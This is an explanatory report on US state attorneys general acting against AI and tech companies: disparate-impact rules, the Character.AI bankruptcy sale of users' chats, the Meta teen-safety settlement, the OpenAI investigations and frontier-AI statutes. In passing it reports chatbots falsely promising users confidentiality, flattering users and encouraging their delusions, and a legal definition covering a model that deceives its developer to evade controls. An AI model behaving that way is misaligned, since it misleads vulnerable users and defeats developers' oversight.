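- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, stopped investigating claims based solely on disparate impact from 30 September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.
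- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its fair-lending rules, with effect from 21 July 2026. It had received about 64,500 comments, and Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that most opposed the change.
- The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional.
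- The FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026.

According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC later sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The guidelines would probably survive in New Jersey, which has incorporated them into its own rules.

The CFPB's argument rests on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which contains no language about effects. The bureau considers legislative history too weak a basis for reading such language in, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains. This is a serious argument, although federal rules had included an "effects test" since 1977. It is much less persuasive for employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the job-discrimination statute. The CFPB still treats a neutral criterion as intentional discrimination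 if a lender adopted it as a proxy for race, but that doesn't help when a model found the proxy without anyone noticing.

Fair-housing groups sued over the CFPB's rule in May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a separate suit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group in October. The rule remains in effect, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments in the May case will continue until 12 January 2027.

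The Office of Legal Counsel makes a broader, constitutional argument that liability for effects alone pressures employers to make decisions by race to even out their numbers. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the Office would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, and any alternative would have to be equally effective. Almost any model that makes useful predictions would pass this test.

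The 14 AGs reply that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite statutes or change state law. They add that disparate impact exposes well-disguised intentional discrimination, and that a company can still justify a practice it needs. Their point about state law is a good answer to the CFPB, whose rule does not affect state statutes, so Campbell could bring much of the Earnest case again under Massachusetts law. The same point is a weaker answer to the constitutional argument, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds states too.

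### The challenge to New Jersey

A federal court in New Jersey may have to decide that question. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued the state's AG and the head of its civil-rights division on 3 September 2026, arguing that the rules violate equal protection and conflict with federal lending law. The association objects that the rules let a claimant use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and don't require the claimant to show a large or statistically meaningful gap (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

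These concerns are reasonable, because national figures give little information about who applied to a particular lender, and the rules' definition of disparate impact sets no minimum gap. But Pacific Legal Foundation's *Lawsuit challenges New Jersey's disparate impact rule*, by the association's lawyers, exaggerates in claiming that lenders have "virtually no way" to defend themselves. A lender can defend a practice by showing why it needs the practice, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

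The association relies heavily on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Inclusive Communities*. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law but limited them so that companies would not resort to racial quotas. One limit is that plaintiffs must prove a specific policy caused the disparity.

AI makes the dispute over quotas harder to resolve. To find a less discriminatory model, a lender can train many versions, compare their approval rates by race, and choose an accurate one with a small gap. New Jersey can argue that the chosen model treats individuals equally, because it doesn't use an applicant's race as an input and scores everyone by the same formula. The association can respond that the lender chose the formula because of its racial results. The Pacific Legal Foundation lists the case as active, and its timeline has no entries after the complaint.

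## Privacy and the sale or misuse of personal data

AGs have won their largest payments in AI-related cases by suing over privacy. Texas alone obtained about $2.8 billion from Meta and Google in 2024 and 2025, although much of that money had little to do with AI. In November 2026, 42 AGs used privacy and consumer law to try to stop Character.AI, which was bankrupt, from auctioning its platform together with its users' private chats. Kentucky had already sued the company over its chatbots' conduct.

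### Three kinds of law

About 20 states have general privacy acts that let people see the data a company holds about them, have it deleted and opt out of its sale. Most also require consent before a company uses sensitive data, such as health information. Biometric laws are narrower but stricter, because they require consent before a company even captures a face or voice print. UDAP statutes rarely mention privacy, but a company that breaks a promise about personal data may violate them by deceiving its customers.

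| Kind of law | What a company must do | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| General privacy act | Honour requests to see, delete or stop selling data | Usually only the AG. California also has a privacy agency, and consumers there can sue over some data breaches |
| Biometric law | Get consent before capturing face or voice data | In Illinois, the people affected. In Texas and Washington, only the AG |
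| UDAP statute | Keep its promises about data | The AG and, in most states, consumers who can show a loss |

Usually only the state attorney general (AG) can sue over a violation of a general privacy act. Some of these acts also require the AG to give a company time to fix a violation before suing. Claims under laws against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP) generally have no such waiting period, so AGs often bring them even where a privacy act applies.

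### Texas's settlements with Meta and Google

In 2011 Facebook began suggesting the names of people in users' photographs. To do this, its software measured the faces in the pictures, including those of people who had never joined Facebook. Texas sued in 2022 under its UDAP statute and its biometric law, which allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already shut the system down. In July 2024 it agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing.

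That sum equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, a small fraction of the number of Texans on Facebook. It is also about three days of Meta's 2024 revenue. The money went to the state, whereas Facebook users in Illinois, who could sue for themselves, had won a $650 million settlement over the same feature.

In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had tracked people's locations after they turned tracking off, misled them about its "Incognito" browsing mode, and collected face and voice data through products such as Google Photos. Google admitted no wrongdoing and said the claims were old and concerned policies it had since changed.

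The Meta case involved AI because facial recognition relies on machine learning, but in the Google case only the face and voice claims did. Neither case concerned a chatbot or any other generative model. The two cases are good evidence that a single AG can obtain a very large payment from a technology company, but much weaker evidence of what a state could win over the training of a language model. Texas has made such a case harder, because since January 2026 its biometric law has exempted the training of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify particular people. The exemption would probably not have protected Meta, since Facebook's feature identified people.

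### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing means using personal data, such as someone's location or browsing history, to set an individual price. Suppose an item costs a shop $5 to supply, and Ann would pay up to $12 for it and Ben up to $9. If the shop has to charge one price, it makes the most profit at $9, earning $8 by selling to both. If it can use their personal data to work out what each will pay, it charges Ann $12, which is $3 more, and Ben $9, for a profit of $11.

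The result changes if Ben would pay only $7. The shop's best single price is then $12, so Ben doesn't buy. With individual prices, he can buy the item for $7, and Ann pays no more than before. An AG who calls the practice unfair therefore has to answer the argument that it helps some poorer customers. Deception is a simpler claim if the shop concealed what it was doing.

At least two AGs opened inquiries in January 2026. New York's Letitia James demanded information from the grocery-delivery company Instacart after a study by consumer groups found that shoppers saw prices that differed by up to 23% for the same item at the same store. Instacart said that it had varied prices at random, without using personal data, and that it had ended the tests. If that is true, the tests were not surveillance pricing. Since November 2025, New York has required shops to tell customers when an algorithm has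 used their personal data to set a price, but it has not banned the practice. Shops can be fined up to $1,000 per violation.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began an inquiry by sending letters to retailers, grocers and hotel businesses asking how they use personal data to set prices. He relied on the state's privacy act, which limits a company to uses of data that its customers would reasonably expect. A shopper who shares a location to find the nearest store probably does not expect to pay more for doing so. Attorneys general need to request this information from companies because a shopper sees only one price and cannot tell whether other people got a better one.

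### Why Character.AI was selling its users' chats

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets or the repayment of its debts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from suing to enforce its own laws, but Kentucky would have to compete with other creditors for payment of any penalties it won.

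On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose offer would set the minimum price at the auction. The bidder had existed for one day. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that it offered $10 million in cash and would also take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose its investment strategy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

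The assets included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Many of the conversations were sexual or concerned self-harm and eating disorders. The company also held IP addresses, location data and risk scores for users it had flagged.

### What users had been told

Character.AI wrote in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed it to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company argued that this clause permitted the sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, adds that the company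 updated the policy on 1 July, while it was trying to sell its assets.

The chatbots gave much stronger assurances. When a user asked one whether their conversation was private, it called itself a "safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told the judge about similar answers. According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the federation enclosed a report in which the site's five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters all said that a researcher's conversation was confidential.

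The July update matters because bankruptcy law's protection of personal data depends on the company's policy on the day it files. If that policy forbids transferring such data to outsiders, the sale must either be consistent with the policy or satisfy extra conditions. The court has to appoint a privacy ombudsman, and it cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break another law. A company could therefore try to avoid these conditions by changing its policy shortly before it files. UDAP law is harder to avoid this way because an AG can rely on what the company told people when it collected their data.

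Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but later ordered the appointment at the urging of the US Trustee and a coalition of states. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes Oregon AG Dan Rayfield thanking the court. The ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, advises the judge and cannot block a sale herself.

### The challenge by 42 AGs

The AGs of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their challenge on 23 November, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). A list of court filings in Jones (2026), *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, gives the date as 20 November. Texas did not join, although it had led a similar coalition in 2015, when the bankrupt electronics chain RadioShack agreed to destroy most of its customer data.

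The AGs objected mainly that the contract did not limit what the buyer could do. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could pass the chats to a related company or resell them without telling anyone. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order transferring the chats without asking users, and that the privacy promises ended once the sale closed.

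This objection is serious, but state privacy acts would still limit the buyer. A company that runs a platform this large has to obey them whatever the terms of its contract, so people in states with such acts could still demand deletion of their data. People elsewhere would have much less protection.

The AGs made several other objections:

- Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court or the states.
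- The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, though the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it.
- The chatbot service itself appeared to break UDAP laws, and no buyer should get it without the safeguards that those laws and newer laws on companion chatbots require.

They asked Shannon to reject the terms and the opening bidder, and to deny that bidder a $350,000 fee if someone else won. They also argued that any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

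Many state privacy acts do not count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a "sale", so the right to opt out of sales may not apply. As a condition of this exemption, California's act generally requires the buyer to keep using the data consistently with the law and to warn people before departing from earlier promises. The AGs have a stronger argument when a transfer would break the company's promises to its users. They also have a good argument about children under 13, because federal law requires a parent's verified consent before a company shares a child's data.

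### The auction and what it left open

Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway. Character.ai valued the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. The cash part was $24.7 million, about two and a half times the opening offer, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

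The company also announced that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. This substantial concession on the states' main concern did not prevent a much higher price. Bradbury (2026) points out in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that adults' chats would still transfer, although users can delete their accounts beforehand.

The exclusion of minors still has two problems. Some children's chats are presumably in accounts registered to adults, because the site relied for years on self-reported birthdates. The buyer also gets the AI models, which the company has disclosed it trains on users' conversations, and these may include minors' chats.

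Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and argues that the chats have to move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts and characters. That is reasonable for active users, but the site had only 12 million monthly users worldwide by October, so millions of the 21 million US accounts probably belong to people who have stopped using it. The court could let the buyer have an old account's chats only if its owner returns and agrees.

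The company describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but users could rely on that only if the contract or the court's order made it binding. Shannon had not approved the sale by 5 December. He had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to close the sale around the end of the month.

### Training on chats collected under an older policy

Suppose a chatbot company collects conversations in 2024 under a policy that promises to use them only to provide the service. In 2026 it adds model training to the policy, emails its users and trains a model on everything it has stored. The company has a fair argument that the new policy lets it use conversations people have after reading the email, but a much weaker argument for using the old ones.

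The FTC took this view in 2004 in a case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. The FTC called this unfair, and the company settled. Most state privacy acts have a similar effect because they require consent for uses incompatible with the purposes a company originally disclosed. Oregon's 2024 guidance on AI says that a company cannot legitimise using data for training by quietly changing an old privacy notice.

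The outcome is much less certain if the 2024 policy let the company use chats "to improve our services". Training a better model improves the service, and many users would expect some training on their chats. An AG could answer that few people would take the phrase to cover a confession to a therapist character, especially if the character had promised confidentiality. An AG could also argue that a child's agreement to a policy may count for little. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI concealed its training on children's chats and failed to get parental consent for children under 13.

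Even if the AG wins, deciding what the company should do is difficult. It can delete the chats, but a model trained on them may retain personal details that someone can later extract. The FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy the model too. Jones cites the FTC's orders against the photo app Everalbum and against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its children's app, Kurbo. The 42 AGs cited such cases when they asked Shannon to exclude from the sale models trained on sensitive data.

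Those orders came from settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed them on an unwilling company. Destroying a chatbot's model could also be far more drastic than destroying a photo app's. If a small share of the training data was unlawful, the company would lose a product built mostly from data it was allowed to use, and its other users would lose the service. A judge might instead order the company to retrain the model without the old chats by a fixed date.

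That requires the company to know which chats went into which model. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are accurate, Shannon could require the ombudsman to examine them before the models are sold. If they are incomplete, lawful models will be much harder to separate from unlawful ones, and the states will have a stronger argument for excluding the models from the sale.

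## How states investigate and sue together

The 42 AGs who challenged the sale of Character.AI's user chats acted as a coalition, as AGs often do against a company that operates nationwide. Such a coalition has no legal powers of its own, so each AG acts under their own state's laws and can leave at any time. Coalitions of more than 40 AGs have written to AI companies and are investigating OpenAI, but no group that large has sued an AI developer over its chatbot. The AGs would like to repeat Meta's child-safety settlement of August 2026, which was worth up to $18 billion.

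### How a coalition works

The National Association of Attorneys General helps AGs find partners. It trains their staff, hosts meetings where they compare cases, and circulates letters for them to sign, but it cannot sue a company or make a member join a case. A separate body, the Attorney General Alliance, set up a bipartisan AI task force in November 2025. One of its leaders, North Carolina AG Jeff Jackson, said, "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait" (quoted in Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*).

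A few lead states do most of the work in a multistate investigation, including drafting the demands, reading the documents and dealing with the company's lawyers. Smaller offices contribute what they can and see evidence they could not have afforded to collect. California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led the investigation of Meta (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Republicans and Democrats each held four of those offices when the investigation began in 2021.

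Before the offices exchange legal analysis, they usually sign a common-interest agreement so that sharing the analysis doesn't give the company a right to see it. Many states also restrict who may see material that an AG has demanded from a company. Companies often agree to let the states share it, because they would rather hand over the documents once than 40 times, and ask for confidentiality in return. A company may also sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the states' deadline to sue while the two sides talk.

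The lead states usually negotiate the terms of any settlement, and each AG then decides whether to sign. Florida helped lead the Meta investigation but refused the settlement. The states and Meta had negotiated for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), but many states joined the talks late. According to the Star Herald, four states were negotiating with Meta around the time of their trial, and other states with their own suits joined those talks.

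### What a letter, an investigation and a settlement can compel

Press reports tend to describe all of these as AGs "taking action", but their legal force is very different.

| Joint step | What the AGs can compel | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Nothing | No penalty, though the letter may later help to prove that the company knew of a danger |
| Investigation | Documents and testimony, under the law of whichever state issues the demand | That state's AG can ask a court to enforce the demand |
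| Settlement | Whatever the company agreed to, once a court enters it as a consent judgment | The court can punish it for contempt |

A company can also refuse to settle, in which case the AGs have to sue and win.

A letter takes little effort to sign, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that many states are ready to sue. In August 2025, 44 AGs wrote to Anthropic and other technology companies, urging them to protect children who use chatbots and social media. That same month, 47 AGs wrote to another group of companies about fake pornographic images. Weaver and colleagues report that 42 AGs made more specific demands that December, telling 13 companies to test their chatbots for safety and warn users about them. These AGs also went beyond children's safety, objecting to chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions.

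On 12 June 2026, New York AG Letitia James went further and served OpenAI with a legally enforceable subpoena on behalf of a coalition. It covered documents about advertising, how OpenAI keeps people using its products, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal*, which saw the subpoena, also listed sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

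The coalition has 42 members, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026), which relies on the *Journal*. Reuters gave no number, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) mentions only "several states". New York and Colorado are among the leaders, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cites *The New York Times*. Groups of 42 AGs also sued Meta in 2023, signed the December letter and challenged the Character.AI sale, but these were not all the same people.

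OpenAI said it took the AGs' concerns seriously and would engage constructively. The subpoena came days after the company filed to sell shares to the public (The Next Web, *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general*, 2026). The timing may have strengthened the AGs' position, because investors want to know about legal risks before they buy. In mid-October the coalition was still investigating and had not accused OpenAI of breaking any law.

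### One joint suit or several

If an investigation doesn't end in a settlement, the AGs must decide whether to sue together. In October 2023, a large group filed a joint complaint against Meta in a federal court in California, while nine AGs sued the company in their own states' courts. The joint complaint let the states share the cost and add a claim under the federal children's privacy law, which AGs can bring only in federal court.

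It also meant a long wait. The judge's *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* explains that the federal courts had grouped the case with hundreds of others brought by families, school districts and local governments against several social media companies. A trial did not begin until August 2026, and it covered only four of the 29 states still in the joint suit. New Mexico sued Meta by itself in its own state court in December 2023 and won a jury verdict in March 2026.

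Separate suits have other advantages for the states. Each AG appears before a local judge and jury and can choose the claims that fit the state's own statute. The company also has to win every case to escape liability. If eight states each had a 25% chance of winning and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would win would be 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The real figure would be lower, because the suits share evidence and legal arguments that could fail everywhere, but still well above 25%.

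The disadvantage is that each of the eight states has to pay for its own case, and their judges may give the company conflicting orders about the same product. That risk gives the company a reason to seek one settlement with all eight states.

### Meta's settlement

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026, accusing it of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and of misleading the public about the danger. The trial was a bellwether, or test case, for the other states in the joint suit. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to defend the company's record when the parties settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's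 in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

The main settlement covers 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Texas settled separately. New Mexico stayed out because it was winning its own case, and Florida's James Uthmeier accused the others of settling for "peanuts", according to Keller (2026) in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

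Reports of how much the states won from Meta differ mainly because they count different cases:

| Case | Who gets the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Multistate settlement | 51 AGs' states and territories | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion |
| Separate settlement | Texas | More than $1 billion |
| New Mexico's child-safety suit | New Mexico | $942 million |

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) shows that the widely reported $18 billion is the maximum from the first settlement plus Texas's. The $942 million is separate and consists of $375 million in penalties that New Mexico's jury imposed and $567 million that a judge ordered in August. According to Keller, New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment in a different case, over data privacy. If that judgment stands and Meta pays it, New Mexico, acting alone, will have won more than all the other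 states together.

Meta will pay the $12.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.2 billion a year, which is 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. According to Verdict, the four states at trial had been expected to seek close to $200 billion in penalties, so the guaranteed sum for all 51 AGs is about 6% of what those four might have sought. Texas did not obviously gain by negotiating alone, since it got roughly $32 per resident, while California will get at least $38.

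For users under 18, Meta also agreed to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms:

- A default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. It covers Instagram and Facebook combined.
- A default block from midnight to 6 am, which again only a parent can lift.
- No notifications by default during school hours or between 10 pm and 7 am.
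- No counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
- A response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.
- The option of a feed that Meta does not personalise.

Meta must also get better at detecting children who lie about their age. An independent auditor will monitor its compliance and can report concerns directly to the AGs. A court order bars the company from making misleading statements about its safety features.

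### Why only eight states sued OpenAI

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October did so separately, although all of them had signed the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that they wanted to try their cases before local juries. New Mexico had shown that this could work by winning a verdict against Meta under a similar consumer-protection law.

That explains why they sued separately. Timing is probably the best explanation for why only eight sued. The states began investigating Meta in 2021 and most waited until 2023 to sue, whereas the October suits came four months after the subpoena to OpenAI. AGs in the June coalition may want to see OpenAI's documents before suing. The eight went ahead with chat logs, whistleblowers' accounts and other evidence that Zweifel-Keegan calls limited. Iowa had already been looking for outside lawyers since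 April, before the subpoena.

Party also matters. Seven of the eight AGs are Republicans, and so were all 15 members of a coalition that Iowa led in August to question OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Zweifel-Keegan sees a trend of Republican AGs suing technology companies, especially over children. But two Democrats, James and Colorado's Phil Weiser, are helping to lead the 42-member investigation, and California's Rob Bonta, also a Democrat, sued OpenAI a month after the eight did. The parties seem to differ more over when and how to sue than over whether OpenAI deserves scrutiny.

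Elections are a weak explanation for why the eight states sued. Six of them were due to elect an AG on 3 November, but so were about two dozen other states, and almost none of their AGs sued.

The separate suits could still end in one settlement. The Meta deal resolved the joint suit and those that AGs had filed in their own states, and it halted a separate trial in Tennessee, according to IAPP.

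### Whether a settlement works as a national rule

Meta called its agreement a "new industry standard", but the order binds only Meta. For that company, it comes close to a national rule, since only Florida and New Mexico have no settlement with Meta over children's safety. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani note in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that individuals and school districts remain free to continue their own suits.

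It is also temporary. According to Fortune (2026), the daily limit and the auditor's work both last five years. A statute would normally stay in force until a legislature repealed it.

The settlement also did not get the scrutiny a statute would. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it on the day the parties filed it, though Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she first questioned the lawyers about the details. She had to decide whether the deal was fair, reasonable and lawful, which is a much narrower question than whether two hours is the right limit for a teenager. Keller objects that the children affected had no real chance to challenge it.

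The states tried to reach Meta's competitors by making about $5 billion of the money depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying the states a similar amount. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) also includes Snap in this condition. If rivals accept, the daily limit for Meta's teenage users falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta has a good argument for this arrangement, since teenagers who run out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. But the company also benefits if its rivals face the same restrictions. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, observe that the deal leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

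Keller describes the contingent payment as a bounty and has found no precedent for it, but the 1998 tobacco settlement is fairly close. Under that deal, cigarette makers that had signed could pay a state less if they lost sales to makers that hadn't, unless the state enforced a law requiring those competitors to set money aside for future claims. State legislatures passed such laws, which bound the competitors. The Meta settlement instead relies on AGs to either persuade other companies to sign or sue them. Clay Calvert of AEI, a think tank, expects the threat of litigation to make a deal more attractive to Google, which owns YouTube, and to TikTok.

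The results so far are modest. TikTok settled about a month later, but only with Alabama. It will pay the state $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other AGs settle with it. Some of TikTok's promises copy Meta's wording, but Keller considers them considerably weaker. The conditional payment therefore gives Alabama a reason to recommend a weaker deal to other states, although the aim had been to spread Meta's. Snap was still fighting the lawsuit West Virginia filed in November.

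A settlement with OpenAI would have the same limits. It would not bind Anthropic or Google, whose chatbots people could use instead, and OpenAI already says it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The terms would also be harder to write, because compliance would be harder to check. An auditor can easily check whether Instagram shuts off after two hours, but checking that a chatbot never encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts means testing it on a wide variety of conversations and repeating the tests whenever OpenAI changes the model.

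## AI-specific state laws and the federal effort to block them

Unlike a settlement, which binds only the company that signs it, a statute can bind every AI developer. Texas, California, New York and Illinois have passed AI-specific laws for their AGs to enforce, but only the Texas and California laws were in force in 2026. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace most such laws with a single, lighter national standard. By early December, Congress had not done so, and the administration's attempts to act without Congress had not led to a court ruling against any state's AI law.

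### Texas's ban on intended harm

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies of any size. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company does so and confirms it in writing, he cannot sue. Otherwise he can seek up to $12,000 for a fixable violation and between $80,000 and $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

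The requirement of intent makes the act much narrower. Florida and Kentucky accuse OpenAI and Character.AI of releasing chatbots that they knew were dangerous, which is very different from intending a teenager's death. Under the act, disparate impact is also not enough to prove an intent to discriminate, so the act would not help with a case like Massachusetts's against Earnest. A Texas AG who wants to sue over a chatbot will probably find the state's old deception law more useful.

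### Three laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address the risk of catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They apply to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

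The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the main duties, which are similar in all three states. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
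| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start dates for New York and Illinois. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

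A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to deter one by itself. The duty to publish may matter more, because it makes companies replace vague assurances of safety, which AGs have trouble challenging as deceptive, with specific commitments. If a company breaks one, an AG can sue over a statement that a court can check against the facts.

### Enforcement so far

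The New York and Illinois laws cannot have produced any cases, because neither has taken effect. In Texas, a company could fix a violation during the 60-day period without the public hearing of it. The best-known state lawsuits over AI in 2026 rely on older or more general laws.

California AG Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. It makes no claim under SB 53, although that law had been in force for more than ten months and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

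One likely reason is the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53.

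### What the executive order told each agency to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He gave instructions to several parts of the federal government:

- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to some money from a $42 billion broadband programme, namely what was left after paying for the networks themselves.
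- Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants.
- The FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems change truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It was to start after Commerce had identified the laws.
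- White House advisers had to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state laws.

Trump told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions applied to the proposed legislation but not to the task force's lawsuits. The White House also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That could reassure AGs somewhat, because most of their AI cases concern those subjects.

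### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Under the US Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution itself, treaties and federal laws. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a federal law, and state AGs do not work for the president. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power.

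The threat to withhold money has a similar weakness, because Congress decides what conditions come with federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against an earlier Trump order that threatened the funding of cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement, because the president could not impose that condition without authority from Congress. States could make the same argument about broadband money, although the government would argue that the broadband statute gives Commerce wide discretion.

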